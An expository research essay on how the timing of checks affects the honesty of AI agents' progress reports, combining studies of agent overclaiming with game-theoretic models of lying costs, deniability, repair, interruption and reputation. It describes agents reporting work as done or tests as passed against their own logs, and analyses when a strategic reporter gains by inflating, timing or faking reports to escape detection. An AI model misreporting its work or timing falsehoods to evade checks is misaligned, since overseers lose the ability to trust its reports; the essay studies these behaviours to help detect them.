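# How the nearness of verification affects the honesty of an AI agent's progress reports

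## What a progress report is and how its honesty is measured

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Some tasks last hours or days, and the overseer (the person or program responsible for the work) seldom follows each step. Instead, the overseer relies on progress reports, which are short statements of what the agent has finished and what result to expect. Yang, He and colleagues observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) that these reports often become the main account of the work in software development. Developers use them to decide what to accept, and later agents use them to pick up where an earlier session stopped.

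A progress report is usually checked later, when a test suite runs, a customer tries the product or an auditor opens the files, and any false statements in it may then come to light. Similarly, financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings, and the earnings announcement later shows how close they came. The wait between report and check varies. The question is whether an agent's reports stray further from what it has reason to believe when the check is far off.

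### The parts of a report

Suppose an agent has ten days to migrate 100 software modules (self-contained pieces of a program) from an old system to a new one. Each day it forecasts how many modules will work on day 10. On day 10 the overseer runs all of them and counts how many work.

The true state of the work is the actual condition of the modules. The agent's best estimate is the number it expects, given what it has seen so far. The report is the number it sends. A check, or audit, inspects the work itself and does not rely on the agent's word. The distance to verification is the time, or the number of steps, between a report and the check that can show that it is false. For example, a forecast made on day 4 and checked on day 10 has a distance of six days.

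Two differences follow. The honesty gap is the report minus the agent's own best estimate at that moment. The report error is the report minus the truth, whether or not the agent knew better. Writing *r* for the report, *b* for the best estimate and *θ* for the final count:

*r* − *θ* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *θ*)

The report error is therefore the honesty gap plus the agent's own error of estimation. Here is how one run might go if 70 modules turn out to work:

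| Day | Distance to check | Best estimate | Report | Honesty gap | Report error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 days | 85 | 95 | 10 | 25 |
| 6 | 4 days | 78 | 88 | 10 | 18 |
| 9 | 1 day | 71 | 81 | 10 | 11 |

The report error falls by more than half because the agent learns more about the project, while the honesty gap stays at 10. An overseer who saw only the reports and the final count might wrongly conclude that the agent became more honest as the check approached.

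If an agent's estimates are right on average, its estimation errors cancel out over many projects, and the mean report error equals the mean honesty gap. But agents' estimates are often too optimistic as well, so an overly optimistic report may accurately state what the agent believes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, review finished coding tasks. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the reviewers put the chance of success at 73 percent on average, but 35 percent of the tasks succeeded.

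"Best estimate" also needs a definition. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer truthful if it matches the world and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. For a count, the most probable value and the expected value can be far apart. Suppose all 100 modules depend on one shared library, and there is a 60 percent chance that all of them will work and a 40 percent chance that only 50 will. The most probable number is 100 and the expected number is 80. An agent that reports 100 is honest by the paper's definition, but its report is 20 too high if the overseer wanted the expected number. The overseer therefore has to specify which number to report, and in the migration it is the expected number.

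### Finished work and forecasts

AI agents make both claims about work already done ("Sixty modules are in place and pass their tests") and forecasts ("Ninety will work on day 10"), often in the same message. Analysts' earnings estimates, by contrast, are forecasts. The training method in *ANTE* (2026) requires both kinds of statement at every step. The agent writes one sentence about only the past and present, then predicts whether a hidden final test will pass. Under its instructions, the agent should not predict failure just because the task is unfinished.

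An overseer can use the log to settle the claim about sixty modules today. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes between an agent's plan, its report and the log of its tool calls (the commands it executed). The agent writes the plan and the report itself. Because the log already exists on day 4, the overseer largely chooses the distance to verification for a claim about finished work, and can cut it to zero by opening the log.

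An inspection on day 4 cannot settle whether the forecast is correct, but an overseer who finds 30 working modules where the agent claimed 60 has good reason to doubt the forecast of 90 as well.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected both forecasts and statements of current progress from eight models doing simulated household tasks. During a run, the forecasts moved closer to the real outcome, but the models increasingly overstated their current progress.

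Overclaiming concerns the past and means reporting work as done, tested or successful when the record of the run shows otherwise. A revision is a change from one report to the next about the same final outcome, such as the drop from 95 to 88 in the table. Researchers call it a walk-down when analysts' forecasts start too high and fall as the announcement nears. The reports in the table fall in the same way, though the entire drop comes from the agent's own estimate.

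Deniability is how easily a false report can later pass for an honest mistake. A false forecast is much more deniable than a false report of current progress. An agent that forecast 95 passing modules can blame a library that broke on day 7, but an agent that reported 60 passing modules when its log showed 30 failures has much less of an excuse.

### Measuring a belief that nobody can see

The truth and the report are fairly easy to record, but the best estimate is hard to pin down. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) determines the correct progress value from the state of the environment before looking at the agent's report, and counts missing, malformed and wrong reports separately.

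A report on finished work can first be checked against the agent's log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as an overclaim when evidence in the agent's own transcript contradicts it, for instance when the agent reports reading a file that it never opened. This method requires no guess about intent, but it depends on a complete record. Yang and colleagues, in their study of coding agents' work reports, examined 395 disputed claims that the agents had conceded or corrected, and for 56 of them the records still did not establish the state of the work.

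A complete log shows what information reached the agent, which may differ from what the agent concluded from it. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reports "All tests passed" after the log has recorded a failure. The paper counts the report as dishonest if the agent's reasoning text just before it notes the failed test, provided that the text reflects the model's judgment. Without evidence of that judgment, the report is false, but there isn't enough evidence to tell whether it is dishonest. For example, the software around the model may have dropped the failed result from a summary, in which case the agent accurately passed on the summary's error. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) also treats a mismatch between report and run as unfaithfulness rather than proof of intent to deceive.

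One way to learn the agent's judgment is to ask for it in neutral circumstances. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) put a model under pressure to state something false, then asked about the same fact neutrally several times and discarded cases with inconsistent neutral answers. They scored honesty by comparing the statement with the neutral answer, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth. In the migration, the overseer could ask a copy of the agent a side question and keep the answer out of the project.

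An agent's estimate changes as results come in, so it matters when the agent is asked for it. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied group discussions among ten agents and asked each agent privately for its answer after every round. An agent that spoke early in a round could change its mind before the private question arrived. The paper therefore repeated the analysis on turns without that lag, comparing what the first speaker said with its private answer from before the round, and what the last speaker said with its private answer from after it. For a progress report, the equivalent is to ask for the agent's estimate immediately before or after the report, with no new test results in between.

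An agent's answer to a private question is another statement, so it may also differ from what the agent believes. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an average correlation of 0.135 across 30 models between the confidence a model stated on an item and the probability it assigned internally to its answer. The internal probabilities are also imperfect, as they stress, so neither measure can be taken as the model's "real" belief.

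Reasoning text is also an imperfect check, because it may not match what the model does. Xiao and colleagues cite a case reported by the company Cohere, in which a model attempted an external upload although its reasoning described answering without tools.

Researchers can also use a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict something from the network's internal activity, instead of relying on the model's words. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, used a probe to predict whether small coding agents would complete their tasks. On database tasks with the largest of their three models, the probe scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for a method based on the probabilities of the output words. If such a probe predicted 78 working modules and the agent reported 88, that would suggest a gap of 10.

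A disagreement between a probe and an agent's report would not establish a lie. A probe finds whatever can be predicted from the agent's internal activity, and the agent may not use that information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model in a simple grid world that correctly reported a wall and then walked into it. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) warned in *Cognitive Dissonance* against reading every disagreement between probe and answer as a lie, because in many cases the probes did better simply by being better calibrated on uncertain answers.

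None of these methods measures the size of an honesty gap very precisely, but the effect of distance can be estimated without a precise measurement. A researcher can take two copies of the agent in exactly the same state on day 5 and tell one that the check comes tomorrow and the other that it comes on day 10. If the news leaves their best estimates unchanged, *b* is the same for both and cancels when one report is subtracted from the other, so the difference between their reports is the difference between their honesty gaps. This condition may fail for forecasts, because an agent that expects an early check might work harder and so have reason to expect a better result. It is much more likely to hold for claims about modules already finished.

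### What else changes when a check comes closer

Besides nearness, a check has a probability of taking place, an accuracy (how reliably it catches a false report) and consequences for the agent or the project when it catches one. In practice these properties tend to change together. If the overseer replaces the day-10 count with a check on day 5, perhaps half of the modules are ready by then, so the inspection covers less. The new check may also be a spot check that happens one week in three, whereas the final count was certain. A bad result may lead only to a conversation on day 5 but to a lost contract on day 10. If the reports improve, any of these changes could be the cause.

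Accuracy matters especially with AI agents, because checks can also supply the feedback on which developers train them. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent can learn the evaluator's mistakes, every agent that performs optimally under that training gives the answers the evaluator believes. For example, if the checker counts a module as working whenever it compiles, meaning that the computer can translate its code into a runnable program, training against this check rewards reports of how many modules compile, and moving the check closer does not fix this.

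The stage of the work is another confounder. Day 2 and day 9 differ in their distance to the check, but also in the amount of work left, the length of the agent's history and the actions open to it. Wang and colleagues note that, in their own comparisons, the factor responsible cannot be identified from a pattern across stages alone. Staged audits, which spread several checks over one task, shorten the distance to the check but usually also raise the number of checks. A clean test holds the state of the work and the check's probability, accuracy and consequences fixed, and varies only the check's date.

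### Some terms from game theory

Economists study reports like these as games, situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the other does. They call statements "cheap talk" if they take no effort to make and nobody can verify them at the time. Typing 95 is as easy as typing 85, and on day 2 no one can show that 95 is wrong. Cheap talk can still be informative when the two parties' interests overlap. The agent has a reason to admit trouble if the overseer sends help to struggling projects, but it has a reason to hide trouble if the overseer cancels them.

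Bayesian updating shifts a belief towards whichever explanation made the evidence more likely. Suppose the overseer thinks an agent is equally likely to be honest or to inflate its reports. Suppose also that an honest agent would forecast 95 on day 2 in 20 percent of projects, and an inflating agent in 60 percent. After a forecast of 95 on day 2, the probability that the agent is honest falls from 50 to 25 percent.

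Reputation is the overseer's current belief about the agent's ability or honesty, which the overseer updates as reports and outcomes arrive. Ability and honesty are hard to distinguish. If an agent forecasts 95 and the final count is 70, its reputation for both suffers, because a poor forecaster and one that inflates its forecasts can produce the same record.

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither party could do better by changing only its own. For example, an overseer might expect every forecast to be 10 too high and subtract 10. If the agent reported its actual estimate of 78, the overseer would take it to mean 68. The agent therefore reports 88, which makes the overseer's subtraction correct. The inflation misleads nobody, but it persists, and every report has an honesty gap of 10. Training that rewards well-received reports could produce the same habit in an AI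 agent without the agent reasoning its way to it.

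## How the distance to a check changes the cost of a false report

Suppose the agent in the migration gains something when its forecast looks better than its honest estimate. A higher forecast might keep the project funded, or earn a better rating from the overseer. Let *b* be the gain from each point of honesty gap (from here on, *b* no longer stands for the best estimate). A gap of *g* points then brings in *bg*. When the check exposes the gap, the agent pays a penalty of *kg*², where *k* sets how severe the penalty is. Its net payoff is:

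*bg* − *kg*²

Each extra point of gap adds *b* to the gain and about 2*kg* to the penalty, so the agent does best where the two are equal, at *g* = *b*/(2*k*). With *b* = 1 and *k* = 0.05, the best gap is 10 points, where the agent gains 10 and loses 5 to the penalty, for a net gain of 5. The net gain falls to 3.75 at a gap of 5 or 15, and to zero at 20. If *b* and *k* describe the rewards an AI agent received in training, its reports may drift towards the best gap without the agent calculating it.

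*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses a general version of this model, in which each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. The penalty may come from later audits, the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Senders in the model almost always exaggerate, but they exaggerate less when the penalty is higher. The increasing steps matter because, if the penalty were proportional to the gap between the report and the truth, the agent would either tell the truth or report the highest number available.

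*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models misreporting by AI agents as all-or-nothing. An agent gains *V* if a bad proposal gets through and loses *L* if an audit detects the misreport. Ignoring the resources spent writing explanations, the agent no longer gains on average by misreporting once the probability of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 30, that threshold is 25 percent.

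Neither formula contains a date. If the overseer moves the check from day 10 to day 5 without changing its likelihood, its accuracy or its consequences for the agent, the best gap is still 10 points. Distance matters only if it changes something in the calculation, which it could do in four main ways.

What the overseer penalises also matters. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, separate a cost of lying, which depends on how far a message departs from the literal truth, from a cost of deception, which depends on how far it distorts the receiver's belief. The penalty *kg*² is a cost of lying. An overseer who subtracts 10 from every forecast is not deceived, so a penalty for deception does little to stop the inflation. In their model, raising the cost of deception even increases the predictable bias.

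### Delay

People often give less weight to a consequence the later it arrives, which economists call discounting. Let *δ* be the share of its weight that a penalty keeps for each day of waiting. At *δ* = 0.95, a penalty due tomorrow counts 95 percent as much as one due today. With the check *τ* days away, the penalty counts as *δ*^*τ* × *kg*², and the best gap becomes:

*g* = *b*/(2*kδ*^*τ*)

When the check is ten days away, the penalty keeps about 60 percent of its weight, and the best gap is 16.7 points instead of 10. When the check is one day away, the best gap is 10.5 points.

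This only works if the agent collects its gain before the check. If the gain also arrives on day 10, the agent discounts both by the same factor and the best gap returns to 10. *Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models grid companies that report their contributions before meter data can confirm them. Part of the reward is held in escrow until after the check. Suppose an auditor checks half of all reports, each reported point earns a reward of 1, and *δ* is 0.95 per period. If companies receive the whole reward immediately, the paper's condition for deterring exaggeration requires a penalty of 2.1 per point when the check is one period away and 3.3 when it is ten periods away. If the whole reward is held in escrow and exaggeration brings no other benefit, a penalty of 1 per point is enough at any distance.

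How much AI agents discount is uncertain, but the available measurements are low. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports daily discount rates below 0.005 in language models, compared with about 0.013 in people, based on a standard questionnaire about smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. Under the formula usually fitted to human choices, weight = 1/(1 + rate × days), a ten-day wait would enlarge the best gap by less than 5 percent for the models and by 13 percent for people. The 67 percent in the example is therefore probably far too high. The models' choices were also unstable. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the later payment about half the time even when only the earlier one could meet its deadline.

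Training can also introduce discounting. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on rewards for its actions, a discount factor sets how much a later reward counts toward an earlier action. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that nearly all training frameworks for language models set this factor to 1. At that setting, a penalty at the end of a run counts as much against a false report on turn 5 as against one on turn 50.

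One exception is GiGPO, a training method that Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested in *ProCredit* with its default discount factor of 0.95 per turn. Over 40 turns, a final penalty would shrink to 13 percent of its weight, and the best gap would be almost eight times as large if the gain came immediately. But at all three model sizes they tried, Ma and colleagues found that their own method worked better without discounting, which gives developers a reason to avoid it. For most current agents, delay by itself is probably a weak influence.

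### Deniability

A forecast can miss because of events that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose each remaining day moves the final count up or down at random, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of the movement) of *s* = 4 modules. If the days are independent, their variances, which are the squared standard deviations, add up:

*σ*² = *s*²*τ*

An honest forecast then typically misses by about 12.6 modules at ten days and by 4 at one day.

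This noise does not by itself enlarge the gap. The overseer sees only the total error, which is the gap plus the noise. If the noise averages zero, the expected squared error is *g*² + *σ*². The *σ*² part adds the same penalty whatever the agent reports, so the best gap stays at *b*/(2*k*).

The gap grows when the overseer makes allowances for noise, which a fair overseer has good reason to do. With *k* = 0.05 and no allowance, a perfectly honest agent would expect a penalty of 8 for a forecast made ten days ahead and 0.8 for one made the day before, so it would do better to make no early forecasts.

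Suppose, then, that the overseer divides the squared error by the variance expected at that distance. The penalty for the gap becomes *kg*²/*σ*², and the best gap is:

*g* = *bσ*²/(2*k*)

Here *k* is on a different scale, because it multiplies an error measured relative to the expected noise. With *b*/(2*k*) = 0.05 and *s* = 4, the best gap is 0.8*τ, or 8 points at ten days and 0.8 points at one day. The same mechanism could make analysts' forecasts fall as an earnings announcement approaches.

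The tenfold difference depends on the overseer's rule. An overseer who ignores any error below two standard deviations would overlook errors of up to 25 modules when the check is ten days away and up to 8 when it is one day away, about a threefold difference. Zhang and colleagues instead fix the tolerated error for each type of report in advance. If the overseer gives every forecast the same tolerance, a distant forecast is allowed no more error than a near one.

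False reports also become harder to deny as the record grows. Across 25 similar projects, the average error would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.5 modules, so a steady gap of 8 modules would stand out, though honest overconfidence could also explain it.

### Repair

An agent that claims 60 working modules when it has 50 may have 60 by the time anyone looks. Suppose it can close the gap by *ρ* modules a day, and the check compares its claim only with the work as it stands on the day of the check. The agent then pays only for the shortfall that remains, *g* − *ρτ*, and the best gap is:

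*g* = *b*/(2*k*) + *ρτ*

With *b*/(2*k*) = 10 and one module repaired per day, the best gap is 20 points when the check is ten days away and 11 points when it is one day away. For a forecast, only extra work counts as repair, because the agent's best estimate already includes the work it expects to do.

Engineers also hide problems and delays. *The Liar's Club* (Ford and Sterman, 2003) quotes a manager at a carmaker who said the rule among its engineers was "don't tell someone you have a problem unless you have the solution". At a defence contractor, team leaders hid in weekly meetings that they were behind schedule. Each hoped another team would have to admit a delay first, which would push back the deadline and give everyone time to catch up.

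Repair is often harder than the formula implies, because other people build on the faulty work in the meantime. Ford and Sterman simulated a chip project with a planned length of 39 weeks. When the teams concealed every known problem, progress looked faster for most of that time, but the project finished 15 weeks later than without concealment. The total work rose from 134 to 200 percent of the project's original scope. In such a project, the shortfall may grow while the agent waits, so an agent that foresees this has less reason to count on repair.

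### Interruption

The check may never come. The overseer might cancel the migration, run out of money or lose interest, or a different agent might take over before day 10. If there is a chance *h* each day that something of this kind happens, the check survives *τ* days with probability (1 − *h*)^*τ*, and the best gap is:

*g* = *b*/(2*k*(1 − *h*)^*τ*)

With *h* = 0.03, a check ten days away takes place 74 percent of the time, and the best gap is 13.6 points instead of 10. If the overseer instead inspects one project in three regardless of the date, the best gap triples to 30 points at every distance.

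Interruption and delay are easy to confuse because their formulas have the same shape. Cavatorta and Groom (2019) show this problem in experiments on patience. People who doubt that a later payment will arrive appear more impatient than they are, and they can seem to have a discount rate that changes with the wait even when it is constant. To separate the two effects in an AI agent, a researcher could guarantee the check and vary only its date. Any difference in the agent's reports that disappears under the guarantee came from doubt about the check.

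### Claims about finished work

Suppose an agent reports on day 4 that 60 modules work, but the log shows 50. Later events can't excuse the false claim, so the overseer has no reason to allow a larger error when the check comes later. The agent can still avoid detection by finishing the missing modules before the check if the overseer looks only at the finished product, but not if the overseer reads the log from day 4.

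Delay and interruption remain. The agent may care less about a distant penalty or doubt that anyone will ever open the log.

| Channel | Best gap one day out | Best gap ten days out | Does it apply to finished work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | |
| Delay (*δ* = 0.95) | 10.5 | 16.7 | Yes |
| Deniability (*s* = 4) | 0.8 | 8 | No |
| Repair (one module a day) | 11 | 20 | Only if the check ignores the log |
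| Interruption (3 percent a day) | 10.3 | 13.6 | Yes |

The sizes in the table come from illustrative numbers, so they don't show which channel is strongest in practice. The last column doesn't depend on those numbers. If an agent's forecasts become more honest as the check approaches but its claims about finished work do not, deniability is the most likely explanation.

### When a nearer check makes reports worse

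So far the gain *b* has been the same every day. If it rises as the check approaches, the gap can grow even though the penalty is closer.

One reason is that the agent runs out of time. An agent that is behind on day 2 can admit it and still catch up. On day 9 it can no longer reach the target by working, and a false report may be the only way left to appear on schedule. If this doubles *b*, the best gap rises from 10 to 20 points. More time to repair therefore makes a false claim safer but also makes an honest admission less damaging. I can't tell from the model alone which effect is larger.

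The overseer may also give later reports more weight. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, when only lying is costly, the bias is proportional to how far each point in the report moves the receiver's belief, and noisier reports move it less. If one point moves the overseer's belief by 0.5 on day 2 and by 0.9 on day 9, and the agent values each point of belief at 1, the agent's best gap between report and truth rises from 5 to 9.

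The gain from a false report can be especially large if a decision depends on a single moment. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analyses contracts that pay out according to the closing price. A trader can profit by pushing the price at the last second, but only if buying and selling are balanced closely enough for the push to change the outcome. With more rounds of trading before the close, such a balance becomes rare and manipulation becomes worthless. Similarly, suppose the overseer will launch the new system if the day-9 forecast is at least 80. An agent that expects 78 gains a great deal by adding two points on day 9, but adding them on day 2 would not affect the decision. The overseer could reduce the temptation by basing the decision on several days' forecasts.

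Finally, an agent may have nothing to lose by lying in its last report. *Eliciting Truthful Reports with Partial Signals in Repeated Games* (Wu, Khodabakhsh and colleagues, 2021) studies customers who report their electricity use in every round and pay for what they report. The utility sees their full use only in some rounds, and it fines them in proportion to any change between consecutive reports. If it sees the full use 70 percent of the time, the fine needed for complete honesty is 1.86 per unit of change in a two-round game but 1.43 in a ten-round game, because a liar has more future rounds to worry about. At fines between about 0.71 and 1, a customer whose full use the utility has seen reports honestly until the last round, then lies again if the utility cannot see the full use in that round, because no later report can contradict the lie.

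### Predictions

The model gives several predictions that experiments and field data can test:

- If the check is certain and the agent does not discount, moving the date will not change the honesty gap in claims about finished work that the overseer checks against the log.
- If delay matters, the gap will shrink as the check approaches for forecasts and finished work alike. Holding back the agent's reward until the check will remove the effect.
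- If deniability matters, distance will affect forecasts much more than claims about finished work, and the effect will be larger in unpredictable projects. It will weaken if the overseer judges many reports together.
- If repair matters, agents will overstate their current progress more when they have time to catch up. Checking old claims against the log will reduce this.
- If interruption matters, a guarantee that the check will take place will improve reports, and it will help most when the check is far away.
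- If the gain rises near the end, the gap will grow just before a decisive check, especially when the agent is slightly short of the target or expects no further dealings with the overseer.

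## How concern for reputation affects when agents report and when they fake

Often nobody sets a penalty for a false report in advance. The agent is worse off only because the overseer trusts it less afterwards and gives it smaller tasks, closer supervision or no more work. How much worse off it is depends on what the overseer infers from the report and its timing. An AI agent has no career to protect, but it has a reputation in this sense if a company assigns tasks based on agents' past records.

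### Building trust in order to spend it

Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes a sender who makes a series of reports to a receiver. The sender may be a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and the receiver does not know which. After each report, the receiver learns whether it was true. A friend tells the truth, while an enemy can either lie and be exposed or tell the truth and keep the receiver's trust until a lie would gain more.

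If a successful lie would gain the enemy 10 this week and 30 next week, it does better to tell the truth this week and lie next week. If the amounts are reversed, it does better to lie this week. The distance to verification is the same for every report, so the enemy's choice depends instead on how much it could still gain from the receiver's trust.

A record of true reports can therefore be weak evidence that the sender is a friend. Suppose the receiver is 80 percent sure of this. If half of all enemies would lie this week, a true report raises that to 89 percent. But if every enemy would tell the truth this week because next week matters more, the receiver stays at 80 percent. In the migration, nine days of accurate reports about small delays may be weak evidence that the agent will be honest on day 10, when the overseer asks if the system is safe to launch.

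### Why experts who want to look well informed hold back

Unlike Sobel's enemy, who cares about what the receiver decides, the expert in *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) wants only to seem well informed. An evaluator hears the report, later sees what happened, and updates a belief about the expert's ability.

Suppose 90 percent of migrations succeed, and the expert receives a private signal, either a warning or an all-clear, that is right 80 percent of the time. After a warning, the chance of success falls from 90 to 69 percent. Success is still more likely than failure, so reporting an all-clear is more likely to match the outcome and make the expert look competent. The expert therefore suppresses the warning and reports an all-clear. An overseer who believed that report would put the chance of success at 97 percent, which leaves an honesty gap of 28 percentage points.

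In this version of the model, experts report honestly only if the chance of success, before they receive any private information, is between 20 and 80 percent. More generally, Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that for almost any continuous type of signal, there is no equilibrium in which experts reveal everything they know. *Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses a case in which experts can convey at most two distinct messages. An expert can convey that the project is ahead or behind, but not by how much. If the evaluator is already nearly certain of the outcome, the expert cannot convey anything.

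The direction in which experts distort their reports depends on whether they know their own ability. In the main examples in *Reputational cheap talk*, experts who don't know their ability move their reports towards what everyone already expects, because an extreme report suggests that their information is bad. Experts who do know their ability exaggerate if the evaluator expects them to report their best estimate.

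These models have a single reporting date, so they don't show directly how reporting changes as a check approaches. They suggest two opposing effects. An agent's information usually improves during a project, which widens the range of cases in which honest reporting benefits the agent. But the overseer's expectations also become firmer, which makes an unwelcome surprise harder to report.

### Why early forecasts can be more credible

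In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026), an analyst chooses when to speak. In the introductory example, an event is equally likely to turn out good or bad, and everyone sees the outcome at the end of the second of two periods. The analyst is equally likely to be an expert or a quack, and only the analyst knows which. An expert may learn the outcome in advance, in period 1 or period 2, while a quack never does. The analyst can make one prediction, in either period, or stay silent. At the end of each period, the analyst receives a payoff that depends only on reputation, meaning the perceived probability that the analyst is an expert.

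Smirnov and Starkov look for an equilibrium in which experts predict the outcome as soon as they know it and never guess. Quacks must then guess some of the time. If quacks never guessed, any prediction would prove that its author was an expert, and every quack would want to make one. If they always guessed, staying silent would prove that someone was an expert. A quack must therefore do equally well by predicting early, predicting late or staying silent.

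We can express reputation as odds, which are the probability of being an expert divided by the probability of being a quack. A reputation of 50 percent means odds of 1, and 80 percent means odds of 4. Let *w*(*x*) be the payoff from odds of *x*, with *w*(0) = 0. Let *A* be the odds just after an early prediction, *N* the odds after silence in period 1, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ the final odds after a correct prediction in period 1 and period 2, respectively. A wrong prediction reduces the odds to zero, because experts are never wrong.

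A quack guesses correctly half the time, so it does equally well by predicting early or late if:

*w*(*A*) + ½*w*(*C*₁) = *w*(*N*) + ½*w*(*C*₂)

An expert who knows the outcome in period 1 is certain to be right, and speaks immediately only if:

*w*(*A*) + *w*(*C*₁) ≥ *w*(*N*) + *w*(*C*₂)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that *C*₁ must be at least as large as *C*₂. If a correct early prediction raised reputation less than a correct late one, experts would wait. The quack's condition then implies that *A* is no larger than *N*. Since beliefs must average out to the initial 50 percent, silence raises the analyst's reputation and an early prediction lowers it until the outcome is known.

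Suppose the payoff is the square of the odds, and an expert who does not yet know the outcome has a 50 percent chance of learning it in each period. Quacks then guess in period 1 with probability 52.5 percent, and those who stay silent guess in period 2 with probability 58.6 percent.

| Choice | Reputation after period 1 | Final reputation if right | Final reputation if wrong | Quack's expected payoff | Payoff of an expert who knows the outcome in period 1 |
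|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict in period 1 | 49% | 66% | 0% | 2.72 | 4.54 |
| Predict in period 2 | 51% | 64% | 0% | 2.72 | 4.34 |
| Stay silent | 51% | 56% | 56% | 2.72 | 2.72 |

The final reputation after silence is the same in both columns because a silent analyst has made no prediction that could turn out wrong. It rises to 56 percent because 25 percent of experts never make a prediction, compared with about 20 percent of quacks.

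Early predictions are slightly more reliable in this example, with 74.4 percent of them right, compared with 73.7 percent of late ones. If a prediction counts as a claim of certainty, every quack's guess has an honesty gap of 50 points and every expert's prediction has none. The average gap is 25.6 points in period 1 and 26.3 points in period 2. Reports closer to the check are a little less honest because a larger share of them come from quacks. The penalty and the accuracy of the check are the same in both periods. Smirnov and Starkov cite studies of earnings forecasts that also find earlier forecasts more informative.

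Agents motivated by money can also need a reward for reporting early. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), an agent can hide from its employer what it has learned about a project. The agent reports a finding immediately only if reporting it later would be worth less to it.

These results can occur without competition between analysts. Shahanaghi (2021), in *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, likewise finds that even news firms with no competitors sometimes publish stories without evidence, because they can't commit to waiting for evidence.

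In Smirnov and Starkov's example, a wrong prediction ruins the analyst's reputation no matter when it was made. In Shahanaghi's (2024) *Investment Timing and Reputation*, even able agents can make mistakes, and a bad investment hurts an agent's reputation more if it was made early. Able agents need to be more confident to invest early than to invest in the last period, so an early mistake is stronger evidence that the agent lacks ability. This effect works against deniability, which makes an overseer more forgiving of errors in distant forecasts.

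### Why the best reputations must bring large rewards

A quack who guesses early is gambling. In the numerical case, the guess leads to final odds of either 0 or 1.9, an average of 0.95, while silence guarantees final odds of 1.27 and a better reputation in the meantime. The quack gambles only because the payoff rises steeply with the odds. If the payoff is the square of the odds, guessing yields an average final payoff of about 1.81 (half of 1.9²), compared with about 1.61 (1.27²) for silence. This difference makes up for the lower payoff from guessing in period 1.

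If the payoff were the probability of being an expert, an early guess would bring an average final payoff of 33 percent, compared with 56 percent for silence, so quacks would stop guessing. But if only experts made predictions, quacks could pass as experts by guessing, so they would want to start again. Smirnov and Starkov prove that if the final payoff rises less than proportionally with the odds, an equilibrium of this kind can have predictions on only one date. A prediction on that date can raise the analyst's reputation.

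Even a payoff that is exactly proportional to the odds rises steeply near the top. Moving from 50 to 90 percent adds 8 to the odds, while moving from 90 to 99 percent adds 90. Smirnov and Starkov argue that some markets for experts have payoffs like this, and cite evidence that financial analysts with an "All-Star" ranking earn more than comparable colleagues. A company that sends all its important work to the agent with the best record would create similar rewards. If it only stopped using the worst agents, the result might not apply.

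Letting the analyst predict until a later date also makes the earlier predictions more reliable. In the numerical case, 73.8 percent of period 1 predictions are right if the analyst can speak only in that period, and 74.4 percent are right if the analyst can also speak in period 2. The extra date makes early silence more attractive to quacks, so fewer of them guess in period 1. The outcome becomes public at the end of period 2 in both cases, so this effect comes from the reporting deadline, not the date of the check. Smirnov and Starkov mention a model by Frug (2018) in which time pressure improves reports instead, because the analyst also chooses what to learn.

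### Why early claims of finished work can be suspect

An expert can know how a project will end well before finishing it. *Make it 'til you fake it* (Boleslavsky and Taylor, 2024) studies an overseer who wants to approve real projects and reject fakes. An ethical agent submits only real work, which takes an uncertain amount of time to produce. A strategic agent is impatient for its reward and can also produce a fake instantly, though faking reduces its payoff somewhat.

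The equilibrium begins with what Boleslavsky and Taylor call a phase of doubt, in which the strategic agent fakes at random moments and the overseer approves submissions at random. Neither could behave predictably. If the overseer approved everything, a strategic agent that lost little by faking would fake immediately. But if every strategic agent did so, the overseer would reject any submission that arrived at the start, and the agents would do better to wait.

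A simplified calculation shows how the phase ends. Suppose that:

- an agent of either type has about a 10 percent chance of finishing real work each day
- approving real work gains the overseer 10, and approving a fake loses 10
- the overseer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is ethical.

The overseer is willing to approve at random only if approval and rejection are equally good. Half of the submissions must therefore be fake, which means fakes must arrive as often as real work. Across many such projects, about 10 percent of those still open would produce a fake each day. Each fake removes a strategic agent from the group still working, so the share of ethical agents in that group grows by about a tenth of its current size each day. It rises from 50 percent to 100 percent in about seven days, and by then every agent that was going to fake has done so.

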